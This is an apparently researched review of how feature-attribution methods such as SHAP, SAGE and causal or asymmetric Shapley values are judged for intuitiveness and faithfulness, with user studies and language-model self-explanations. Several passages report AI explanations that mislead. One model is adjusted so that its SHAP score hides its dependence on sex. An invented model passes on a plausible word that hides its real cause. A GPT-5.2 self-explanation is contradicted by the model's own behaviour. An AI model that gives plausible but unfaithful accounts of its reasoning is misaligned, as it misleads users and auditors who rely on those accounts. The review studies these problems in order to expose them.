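People call an explanation intuitive for at least three reasons. It may agree with what they already know about the subject, divide credit among causes the way they would, or be convincing or easy to use. An explanation can be intuitive in one of these senses and not another, even for the umbrella model. People expect rain to top the list, although the model ignores it. Someone who learns the model's rule might give all the credit to umbrellas, or might credit rain as the reason for the umbrellas. A tidy bar chart could convince both people, whichever feature it puts first.

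Researchers don't agree on names for these qualities. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the same word for how coherent and understandable an explanation seems. It treats utility, which is whether an explanation helps users reach a goal, as a separate quality. An explanation can be intuitive in one sense and not in another, so it helps to know which sense a study measured.

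### People as a standard for sharing credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for comparing explanations with people's judgement. They assume that a good explanation of a model should match those of people who understand it. They therefore used models that anyone could understand and recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

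One model gave a sickness score of 5 to a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 to a patient with both, and 0 to a patient with neither. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. If a healthy patient is the baseline, the first symptom added raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average of these, 1. Switching off one symptom at a time would instead give each a value of −3.

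For the other model, 52 people read a story about three men whose joint earnings depended on the highest score among them. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so together they earned 5 dollars. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. Either of the first two men could have earned 4 dollars alone, so they split that sum equally, and the best scorer gets the last dollar. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer to each problem with SHAP and two rival methods, and found much stronger agreement with SHAP.

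Two later studies used similar problems. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), 34 people saw a decision tree for the risk of a disease. Fever and cough raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and the most common answer divided the 60-point increase equally between the two symptoms, as SHAP does. In the other study, Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 people about four rules for combining fever, cough and headache. Shapley values matched people's answers, while the Saabas method, an older shortcut for decision trees, differed significantly from those answers for several nonlinear rules.

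These studies support Shapley's way of sharing a total, at least for small problems. This is useful because faithfulness doesn't always determine how to share it. For example, nothing in the bus model determines how to divide the extra 1 that rain and rush hour produce together, so it seems reasonable to consult people's sense of fairness.

Some of the tests were easy to pass, though. Any method that treats interchangeable features alike will split the 60 points equally. The most common answer may also have come from a small share of the participants, and people dividing prize money may be thinking more about fairness among friends than about explaining a prediction.

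A bigger limitation for global scores is that participants knew the rule and never had to consider what one feature reveals about another. They judged how to share the values $v(S)$, but not how to calculate them, so their answers give no reason to prefer marginal, conditional or causal removal of features.

### How people explain events

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) argues more broadly for studying people. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about good explanations. In his view, the experts who best understand a model are poorly placed to judge what will help a lay user.

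Miller draws four main findings from this literature. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They expect an explanation to give one or two causes, and cognitive biases influence which ones they select from the many available. They find statistics unsatisfying unless a causal explanation comes with them. Finally, explaining is social, and speakers adapt what they say to what they think the listener believes.

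A list of global importance scores does badly by these standards. It gives every feature a number, doesn't compare the outcome with a particular alternative, and offers statistics without causes. But Miller deliberately concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events, so his findings may not apply to a summary of a whole dataset. His findings also concern what people accept. He describes people's selection of causes as biased and notes that the most likely explanation isn't always the best one for a person. Designers can therefore use his findings to present a true explanation well, but not to determine whether it is true.

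In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) use psychology to choose between ways of filling in unknown features. They start from norm theory, which holds that people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative. In a Shapley value, the distribution that supplies the unknown features represents what is normal.

Heskes and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Both the temperature and the prediction were rather low for October but high for December. Marginal removal explains the two days almost identically, mostly by temperature. Their causal version, which accounts for season's effect on temperature, credits both season and temperature and explains the two days differently.

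They also cite Spellman's *Crediting Causality* (1997) as evidence that people give most of the credit for a chain of events to its root cause. Spellman's more specific hypothesis is that people judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. This favours the root cause only if it made most of the difference to that probability.

The umbrella model illustrates both possibilities. It predicts lateness on half of all days. On a wet day, rain raises the probability of that prediction from 50 to 100 per cent and umbrellas add nothing, so rain gets all the credit. If people carried umbrellas on only 60 per cent of wet days and on 40 per cent of dry ones, rain would raise the probability from 50 to 60 per cent, and seeing umbrellas would raise it from 60 to 100. By Spellman's rule, umbrellas would then get four times as much credit as rain.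 Experiments on chains of events have found that people sometimes favour the first event and sometimes the last.

Heskes and colleagues also mention a competing theory, closer to the ordinary Shapley value, in which people imagine the events in different orders and average over them. They conclude that the better way to share credit along a chain may depend on the context, and they call for user studies on whether causal Shapley values meet practitioners' needs. They didn't run one, so their case that the method is intuitive rests on how people explain other things.

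### Known cancer genes at the top of the list

Agreement with domain knowledge is the kind of intuitiveness that scientists can check most easily. Covert and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a model based on a weighted sum of its inputs, to distinguish four subtypes of breast cancer by the activity of 50 genes. They calculated the model's SAGE values and found that genes with a known link to breast cancer had the highest values. BCL11A, which earlier research had linked to a particularly aggressive form of the disease, ranked first, and BRCA1 and BRCA2 also ranked high.

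Covert and colleagues had picked a small set of known breast cancer genes by hand and drawn the rest of the 50 at random, so the ranking shows that the known genes stood out from a random selection. That is still informative, because noise would be very unlikely to produce it. If ten of the 50 genes were known, for example, a random ranking would fill the top five places with known genes about once in 8,400 tries. A serious mistake in the data, training or code would probably also have prevented this result.

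The result is weaker evidence that the scores are faithful to the model, because many unfaithful lists would also have favoured the known genes. For example, a ranking of the genes by how well each predicts the subtype on its own would probably do so, although it never uses the model.

As with the umbrella model, the check can also count against a correct list. If the model had ignored BRCA1 because other genes carried the same information, a correct list would rank BRCA1 near the bottom, and a cancer researcher would trust the list less.

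Surprising results are also easy to explain after the fact. Among the genes with no known link to breast cancer, SLC25A1 ranked highest, and Covert and colleagues point out that it has a documented link to lung cancer. That link may be a real clue, but the literature on genes and cancer is so large that one could probably make a similar remark about many other genes. The check would be stricter if researchers wrote down beforehand which genes they expected to rank high and which results would count against the method.

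### Can people judge whether an explanation is faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg think people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The same problem affects benchmarks in which people mark the words that matter, because people mark what a model *should* use. An explanation should work equally well when the model has used something else and got the answer wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg cite Lundberg and Lee's paper as an example of confusing plausibility with faithfulness.

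The argument is convincing for models that nobody understands, which are the ones people most want explained. It is weaker against Lundberg and Lee's experiments, because the participants understood the models. Researchers can reasonably test a method on simple models and then use it on complicated ones. But if they know a model's rule, they can compare the explanation with the rule directly. People's opinions are then useful only for questions that the rule leaves open, such as how to divide credit for a joint effect.

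Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that explains a model's decisions about texts by highlighting words. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words, and when it is wrong, the system highlights random punctuation. If the model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a user who notices the pattern can reverse the other 20 answers and get all 100 right. The highlights are useful even though they misrepresent what the model relied on. A real system would rarely detect the model's errors so reliably, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a weak link between nice-looking explanations and correct answers would improve users' performance.

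Such an explanation could do harm when people rely on it for something else. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) take the argument further in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, where they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. They regard plausibility as the explainer's goal, while the user wants to understand how the model reached its decision. When the decision is wrong, a system that aims to be plausible will still produce a convincing explanation for it. They compare the difference this makes to the difference between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie.

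One of their invented examples is a two-stage model that classifies film reviews, like the one Ju and colleagues built. The first stage passes selected words to the second, and its designers have trained it to select the words that people would mark. A reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The first stage treats the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then passes on "disappointed", the word a person would mark. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. Although the second stage received only "disappointed", that word gives the reader a false idea of why the model called the review negative.

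Analysts can create a similar problem with global scores without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose an analyst computes several rankings of the same model's features and reports the one that looks most sensible. That ranking cannot then be used to check whether the model is sensible, because the analyst would have discarded it if it had looked strange.

The second paper gives people's expectations some weight. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even an accurate explanation can mislead if readers take it to mean something else. They trained a classifier to guess the predictions of two-stage models from only the positions of the words that the first stage had selected. On news articles in four categories, the classifier was right 35 to 42 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The positions therefore contained information that no reader would look for, although this doesn't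 prove that the second stage used it. So Jacovi and Goldberg ask for explanations that are faithful and whose ordinary reading is also the correct one. Researchers need people to test the second requirement because it depends on how readers understand the explanation.

### What people do with explanations

Even data scientists often misunderstand global importance scores. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income from census data and one of two tools for explaining it. One tool was SHAP, and the other plotted each feature's separate contribution in a generalised additive model (GAM). The task included six common problems, several of which the researchers had planted in the data. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six. Only three participants noticed the consequences of including education twice under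 different names, which can split its importance between the two copies.

Participants were nevertheless fairly confident that the explanations were reasonable, rating them 5.0 out of 7 on average. The researchers had also changed the ages of some high earners to 38, which produced a strange peak in the plots. One participant accepted the peak, commenting, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

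Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw the real explanations, and the others saw versions with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their confidence that the explanations were reasonable or in how ready they thought the model was for deployment. However, the group with the false explanations had less confidence in the model itself.

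This result is evidence against the idea that readers will reject a false explanation because it looks odd. When the explanation made no sense, readers tended to blame the model, which was the same in both groups. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that readers trusted both versions equally, and more experienced participants were more sceptical about deployment. But many participants had little basis for a judgement. When Kaur and colleagues asked what the score axis of the global plot represented, 1.9 per cent described it accurately and 48 per cent showed no understanding of it.

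An explanation may also be easy to accept because it leaves things out. Okeson and colleagues first showed seven developers the usual ranking of features by mean absolute SHAP value, then several rankings of the same features by other summary statistics. The developers became less certain that they understood the model because they saw more of its complications. They also worried about how long it would take to compare rankings in their own work. The extra uncertainty was a sign of better understanding here, though a study of seven people is only suggestive.

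People may also confuse what the model does with what is true. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), participants used SHAP or LIME explanations to predict a model's output for a case that the model got wrong. Of the 22 people with SHAP explanations, 15 gave the correct label and so failed to predict the model's output. They may have relied on their own judgement of the case instead of the explanation.

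Whether explanations improve people's work is less clear. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) reports an experiment in which people did a task with and without SHAP explanations. The explanations made no significant difference to their success, and did not appear to help more when they agreed with human intuition. However, the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a large effect, as its 95 per cent interval ranges from roughly halving the odds of success to multiplying them by 2.6.

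The explanation people like best may not be the one that helps them most. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) presents a method for explaining image classifiers and a study with 43 people and 976 trials. Participants had to name the object in an image after seeing only the parts an explanation had marked, and they also chose the explanation they thought was best.

| Method | Chosen as best | Object named correctly |
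|---|---|---|
| MorphoSHAP | **60.1%** | 89.7% |
| SHAP-BPT | 24.6% | 85.6% |
| Grad-CAM | at most 15.3% | **91.7%** |

Grad-CAM, an older method that highlights pixels, was far less popular than MorphoSHAP but slightly better for naming the object. The gap in naming was only two points, so the main finding is that a large difference in preference came with almost no difference in usefulness. Neither column measures faithfulness, because people can recognise a dog from its face even if the classifier relied on the grass behind it.

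### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can give reasons in ordinary prose, which makes their explanations easy to read and often persuasive. Jacovi and Goldberg used generated text as their example of plausibility without faithfulness. If a component learns to explain decisions by imitating explanations that people wrote, its output will sound right, but it may not describe how the model decides.

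Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested self-explanations without asking anyone whether they were convincing. In their experiment, a language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another language model then predicts what the first will answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the accuracy of these predictions, the explanation's score is

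$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of prediction errors that the explanations remove. For example, if the explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, the score is 25 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own behaviour that an outside observer lacks.

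But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men or making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. The principle sounds reasonable, but GPT-5.2 contradicted it by making the car swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

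This test avoids much of Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement, because it scores an explanation by how much it helps to predict the model's answers to other questions, not by whether it seems right. Their random highlights would help little with this. However, the predictors in the experiment were language models, so the results don't show that people would benefit as much. People may benefit less, as the SHAP users who gave the true label instead of the model's suggest.

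The choice of questions also matters. The two questions in a pair differ in at most two features, and Mayne and colleagues took both from real records to keep them realistic. Using real records becomes a problem when features depend on one another. Suppose the umbrella model could generate an explanation of itself, and the explanation falsely named rain as the feature it relied on. Someone who believed this would still predict every answer correctly, because rain and umbrellas always occur together in the records.

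## Why do dependent features set the two criteria against each other?

When features are independent, as in the bus example, every rule for filling in missing features gives the same scores. But the scores can differ greatly if features depend on one another, as Sarpong and Commey point out. We then have to decide if a feature should get credit for what it reveals about other features, or for its influence on them. People who know the subject often think it should. But the model may not use the feature at all, and a list that credits it can then look right while misdescribing the model's rule.

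### Three removal rules and a change to the averaging

Suppose we want to explain the prediction for one row of data, $x$. We know the features in $S$ and have to fill in the others, $X_{\bar S}$. The value of $S$ is the average prediction over the filled-in rows:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S} \sim q}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The removal rules differ only in the distribution $q$ that supplies the missing values.

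| Rule | Distribution $q$ |
|---|---|
| Marginal removal | $P(X_{\bar S})$ |
| Conditional removal | $P(X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S)$ |
| Causal removal | $P(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S))$ |

If we know that it is raining and have to fill in whether people are carrying umbrellas, marginal removal picks "yes" or "no" with equal probability, while conditional and causal removal always fill in "yes". If we know that people are carrying umbrellas and have to fill in whether it is raining, conditional removal still fills in "yes", but causal removal picks either answer with equal probability because umbrellas don't cause rain. For a global score, we can average the local scores over the data or compute the loss of the average prediction, as SAGE does.

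Asymmetric Shapley values change the averaging instead. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give each order $\pi$ of the features a weight $w(\pi)$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\big[v(\text{$i$ and all features before it}) - v(\text{all features before } i)\big].$$

Ordinary Shapley values weight all orders of the features equally. Asymmetric Shapley values give zero weight to any order in which an effect comes before its cause. The scores still add up to the total, but two features that contribute equally no longer have to get equal scores. Frye and colleagues combine this weighting with conditional removal, and Heskes and colleagues also combine it with causal removal. The two combinations give the same scores if we know the full causal order and there are no hidden common causes.

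The names in this literature are confusing. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write $do(S)$ and say "interventional" Shapley values, but they mean marginal removal. Heskes and colleagues chose the word "causal" because "interventional" was already taken. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, use another name, do-Shapley values, which they equate with causal Shapley values. However, they average the outcome $Y$ of a causal model, not the output of a separately trained predictor, so their scores explain the causal model.

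A paper that reports "SHAP values" without further detail has probably used marginal removal. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but estimated it with marginal removal, and almost all current packages compute only the marginal version, according to Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) in *shapr*. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, also use marginal removal by default. *shapr* describes one of the exceptions, a package that offers conditional, causal and asymmetric values.

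### Season and temperature

Heskes and colleagues use a model of bicycle rentals to show how much the rules can differ. The model has two features, season ($x_1$) and temperature ($x_2$). Season affects temperature, but the model's prediction, $f = b x_2$, depends only on temperature. Both features have a mean of zero, and the average temperature for a given season is $a x_1$.

With neither feature known, the average prediction is 0. With temperature known, it is $b x_2$, whether or not we also know the season. The rules can therefore disagree only about the value of knowing season alone. Marginal removal draws the temperature from the whole year, so this value is 0. Conditional and causal removal draw it from days in the same season, so the value is $ab x_1$. Averaging over the two orders gives

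$$\phi_{\text{season}} = \tfrac12\,(ab x_1 - 0) + \tfrac12\,(b x_2 - b x_2) = \tfrac12\, ab x_1, \qquad \phi_{\text{temperature}} = b x_2 - \tfrac12\, ab x_1.$$

The asymmetric value uses only the order in which season comes first, so season gets $ab x_1$ and temperature gets $b x_2 - ab x_1$. Season gets none, half or all of its indirect effect, depending on the method.

Suppose each degree adds 100 rentals, and the average temperature is 15 degrees over the year, 17 in October and 5 in December. On a 13-degree day in either month, the model predicts 200 fewer rentals than the yearly average.

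| Method | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Conditional or causal | +100 | −300 | −500 | +300 |
| Asymmetric | +200 | −400 | −1,000 | +800 |

Marginal removal gives the same explanation for both days, which is accurate because the model made the same calculation twice. The other methods treat 13 degrees as cold for October and warm for December, as a person would.

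The two real days of about 13 degrees, one in October and one in December, followed this pattern, although the model for those days was a large set of decision trees with seven features. Asymmetric values put most of the emphasis on season, and causal values fell between the asymmetric and marginal ones.

Heskes and colleagues call the marginal account counterintuitive. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), however, fraud analysts and other participants in 3,735 case reviews rated a form of marginal removal the clearest of eight methods. None of the eight was causal.

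Conditional and causal removal agree in the rental example only because the unused feature is the cause. In a second example from Heskes and colleagues, the unused feature is the effect: a model of hotel occupancy uses season and ignores temperature. Conditional removal again gives the unused feature half of the shared credit, but causal removal gives it none, because changing the temperature would not change the season. We can compare all the methods on two models of bus lateness, one that uses only the umbrella column and one that uses only the rain column.

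| Method | Model uses umbrellas: credit to rain | Model uses rain: credit to rain |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | 100% |
| Conditional | 50% | 50% |
| Causal | 50% | 100% |
| Asymmetric | 100% | 100% |

Umbrellas get the rest of the credit in each case. Someone who expects rain to matter would prefer the bottom row, but that row is the same for both models, so it can't show which column a model uses. The conditional row can't show this either. The causal row distinguishes the models, but it gives rain half the credit in a model that ignores the rain column.

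### Should an unused feature score zero?

One argument for marginal removal is that a feature is not important to the model if changing it can never change a prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state this as the Dummy axiom, which requires feature $i$ to score zero if $f(x_i, x_{-i}) = f(x_i', x_{-i})$ for any two values of feature $i$ and all values of the other features.

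Conditional Shapley values satisfy Shapley's own dummy condition but can break Sundararajan and Najmi's condition of the same name. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that Shapley's condition applies to the value function $v$, while theirs applies to the model $f$. Under conditional removal, knowing the value of rain changes the expected output of the umbrella model, so rain is not a dummy in $v$ even though it is one in $f$. Shapley's uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't help us choose between removal rules.

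They found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used three of the ten features, but conditional removal also gave credit to the other seven. This was partly because they estimated the conditional averages from only the rows that matched the patient's known values. When a patient's values are all unique, the only matching row is the patient's own, and every feature gets the same score regardless of the model. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Smoothing helps, but the scores then depend on how much smoothing the analyst chooses.

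Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reach a similar conclusion from causal reasoning. They distinguish a feature of something in the world from the number that someone enters into the algorithm. The algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between rain, umbrellas and buses. If we set the inputs in $S$ and leave the others alone, the others keep their usual distribution:

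$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

The right-hand side is marginal removal, which Janzing and colleagues consider the causally correct rule for explaining an algorithm. On their view, SHAP's software was right to "approximate" the conditional version with it. They disagree with Heskes and colleagues about whether the intervention changes only a number in a computer or something in the world, which can then affect the model's other inputs. Heskes and colleagues take the second position.

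Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, where they took the correct contribution of feature $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Marginal values were much closer to this standard than conditional ones, on both simulated data and smartphone sensor data. However, marginal removal gives exactly this formula for a linear model, so the result was almost guaranteed. The experiments show how far apart the two definitions can be, but not which one is right.

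Chen and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a larger dataset, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). They used a linear model to predict whether each of 25,535 people would die within five years. The model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Its AUC was 0.772, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

BMI scored zero under marginal removal. Conditional removal with only the model's four features gave results similar to marginal removal. When Chen and colleagues added BMI to the features they were explaining, without changing the model, BMI got credit and the other features became less important. BMI is informative about waist circumference, so knowing it changes what we expect the model to predict.

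A conditional ranking depends on which unused columns are in the table. Suppose a model uses only the rain column. If we add nine perfect copies of that column to the data, each of the ten columns gets a tenth of the credit, so the only feature the model uses looks minor.

Chen and colleagues still see a use for such scores. A model that excludes a sensitive feature may depend on it through other features, and conditional removal can reveal this, as can a simple check of correlations. Sundararajan and Najmi regard the same result as a false alarm, because an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model uses the sensitive feature. Behind this disagreement are two requirements familiar from work on fairness. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute, while individual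 fairness concerns whether the prediction function responds to it. A conditional score is relevant to demographic parity and a marginal score to individual fairness.

### Inputs that can't occur

The main objection to marginal removal is that it combines values that never occur together. Frye and colleagues point out in their paper on asymmetric values that, in census data, it can produce a person whose marital status is "never married" and relationship is "husband". A trained model will return a number for this person, but nothing in its training determined what that number should be.

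*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) develops this objection. The "data manifold" is the set of realistic inputs. Many functions can agree on all of these inputs but differ elsewhere. Marginal removal gives these functions different scores, while conditional removal gives them the same scores because it uses only realistic inputs.

They showed how someone could exploit this. They trained a neural network to predict whether people in the census data earned more than 50,000 dollars, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data. The global score for sex fell to zero under marginal removal, but the two models had similar scores under conditional removal.

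If the adjusted model in this experiment no longer responds to the sex column, the marginal score of zero correctly describes how it uses that column. But a reader could wrongly conclude from the zero that men and women now get different predictions less often. The conditional score avoids that mistake, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the model uses the sex column, since the score would be much the same if the model had never used it.

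A second experiment shows how impossible inputs can distort scores. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 data points with 20 features. In 99 per cent of the points, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features were copies of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100 per cent accuracy. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if it gave the first five features the five highest scores.

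With very little noise, about a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong, and at the highest noise level two-thirds were. Conditional removal made far fewer errors. Marginal removal did worse because it mixes features from points with different hidden values. The mixed points look like outliers themselves, so the model flags them even when the five unusual features are missing. However, the correct answer here describes how the data were generated. The model could in principle detect the outliers in some other way, although it must respond to the broken pattern somehow.

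Global scores can go wrong in the same way. For another artificial dataset, Frye and colleagues suggest thinking of the two features as disease severity and treatment intensity, and of the target as death. Severe cases get more intense treatment and die more often, but at any given severity, treatment slightly lowers the risk. A decision tree learned these probabilities precisely. Marginal removal gave too much weight to rare combinations, such as intense treatment for a mild case, and therefore gave treatment a negative score, as if the feature made the model less accurate. Conditional removal gave it a positive score.

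This problem is more serious for some models than others. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so it behaves no differently on unrealistic inputs, but a neural network may behave erratically on them. Even then, a marginal score describes something real about the function. For example, permutation importance detected the two features whose effects nearly cancelled in the model that Ewald and colleagues trained. That information is more useful to someone who expects the inputs to change than to someone who wants to know how the model handles ordinary cases.

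Causal removal can also produce impossible inputs. When we set umbrellas to 1 and leave rain to chance, half of the resulting rows have umbrellas on a dry day. Setting a cause and letting its effects follow gives realistic rows, but setting an effect may not. Asymmetric values avoid the problem if the causal order is complete and there are no hidden common causes, because they never reveal an effect before its causes.

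### What causal knowledge adds and what it costs

Marginal removal also excludes indirect causes by design, because it measures only the direct effect of changing an input. A genetic marker that influences a prediction through blood pressure and weight would score zero if the model used only those two features.

The census model shows how much an indirect effect can change a global ranking. In their 2019 paper, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, native country and race before the model's eight other features, such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small score under ordinary conditional removal but the largest asymmetric score. That score amounted to about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy, which is substantial because 76 per cent of people were in the same income class. Sex got this credit because it helps to predict later features that the model uses,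 such as occupation and working hours. The asymmetric ranking therefore describes a social pattern that the model picks up, much more than it describes which columns the model relies on.

Such scores need causal information that can't be obtained from the model. A complete causal graph is rarely available, so Heskes and colleagues require only a rough causal order of groups of features. For the bicycle data, they put the time trend first, then season, then all the weather variables. The analyst must also decide whether the features in each group are related because they share a hidden cause or because they affect one another.

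These decisions can determine the result, even when the data are identical. If we put all the features in one group and assume hidden common causes, causal removal becomes marginal removal. If we instead assume that the features affect one another, it becomes conditional removal. Even a correct graph may not be enough, because hidden common causes can make the effect of an intervention impossible to calculate from observations. Witter and colleagues made it easier to check whether the calculation is possible. They proved that if the effect of intervening on each feature separately can be calculated, so can every value used in the Shapley formula.

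Asymmetric values are especially sensitive to the assumed order. Heskes and colleagues show this with the exclusive-or function (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. Suppose the features are independent fair coin tosses and the prediction is 1. The average prediction is ½ when neither feature or only one is known, and rises to 1 when both are known. Ordinary Shapley values divide this increase equally, so each feature gets ¼.

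Now suppose we draw an arrow of strength zero from the first feature to the second. The model and the data don't change, and the marginal, conditional and symmetric causal scores stay at ¼ each. The asymmetric scores change to 0 and ½, because the first feature now always comes before the second, when it is useless on its own. Heskes and colleagues also varied the strength of the link. As it approached zero, the symmetric causal scores approached the marginal ones, while the asymmetric scores stayed far apart.

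A defender of asymmetric values could reply that the order of the features contains information even if the link between them has no strength. If the first feature comes earlier in time, it does reveal nothing until the second arrives. But then the scores depend on a claim about timing that neither the model nor the data can test, and an analyst who reversed the order would get the opposite ranking.

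Symmetric causal values have a different weakness. They average over all feature orders, including those in which we set an effect before its cause, so season gets only half of its indirect effect through temperature. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) criticises them for not following the way the data arise.

### What each score claims

The methods answer different questions, so the scores can disagree without any of them being miscalculated.

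| Score | What it claims | What it can be faithful to |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | How the prediction changes when we enter this value and the missing inputs don't adjust to it | The function, including its output for unrealistic inputs |
| Conditional | How learning this value changes the prediction we expect | The model's predictions together with the dependence between features |
| Causal | How the prediction would change if we set this feature in the world | The function together with the causal graph |
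| Asymmetric | How much this feature adds once we know its causes | The model's predictions together with the causal order |

Of these scores, the marginal one is closest to faithfulness in the sense of representing what the model does. The others describe the model together with its surroundings, so a mistake about those surroundings can make them wrong. For example, if an analyst wrongly believes that umbrellas cause rain, causal removal assigns all the importance in the umbrella model to umbrellas. This matches the model's rule but answers the causal question incorrectly, and no test of the model would expose the error.

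As with SAGE's conditional definition, the better a model is, the more its conditional scores reflect the data instead of the model. In their 2020 paper, Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted LSD use from people's use of ten other drugs. The forest's conditional scores agreed with scores from retraining a model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features. This agreement is useful to a scientist who wants to know which drugs predict LSD use, but less helpful to someone who wants to know which of several good models relies on which drug.

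Readers are most likely to misunderstand a score of zero. Raskutti and colleagues list several meanings of "irrelevant", and the umbrella model shows that a feature can be irrelevant in one sense but relevant in another.

| Meaning of "irrelevant" | Is rain irrelevant? | Are umbrellas irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the feature never changes the model's prediction | Yes | No |
| The feature alone reveals nothing about lateness | No | No |
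| The feature adds nothing once we know the other one | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the feature in the world doesn't affect lateness | No | Yes |

Rain's marginal score of zero is true in the first row's sense, but a reader who knows about buses will probably interpret it in the last row's sense and reject it. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the first and third meanings agree under conditions that include the features fully determining the target and no feature being redundant. Rain and umbrellas fail the redundancy condition because each determines the other. Raskutti and colleagues also argue that researchers shouldn't benchmark methods against one another unless the methods target the same meaning.

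Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from experiments with loan and gene data, and recommend choosing between scores that are "true to the model" and "true to the data" based on the application. Causal scores don't fit neatly into either category, because they depend on both the model's function and a causal graph, which contains information that isn't in the data.

Heskes and colleagues partly reconcile the two criteria by reporting the direct and indirect parts of each causal score separately. For the umbrella model, all of rain's credit would be reported as indirect. Readers would see the cause they expected and also see that the model doesn't use the rain column. The direct part is harder to interpret for a feature that the model does use. On the 13-degree day in December, temperature has a direct effect of +300 rentals, although the model's rule lowers the prediction by 200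 for that temperature. They differ because half of the score compares 13 degrees with a typical December day, and the model has no information about what is typical for December.

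## How is a synthetic ground truth built, and what is it the truth about?

One way to test an explanation method is to build an artificial case in which the right answer, called the ground truth, is known in advance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of the term. Ground truth can be about the data, meaning which features produce the target or are associated with it, or about the model, meaning which features influence its predictions, even if the model has learned the wrong relationships.

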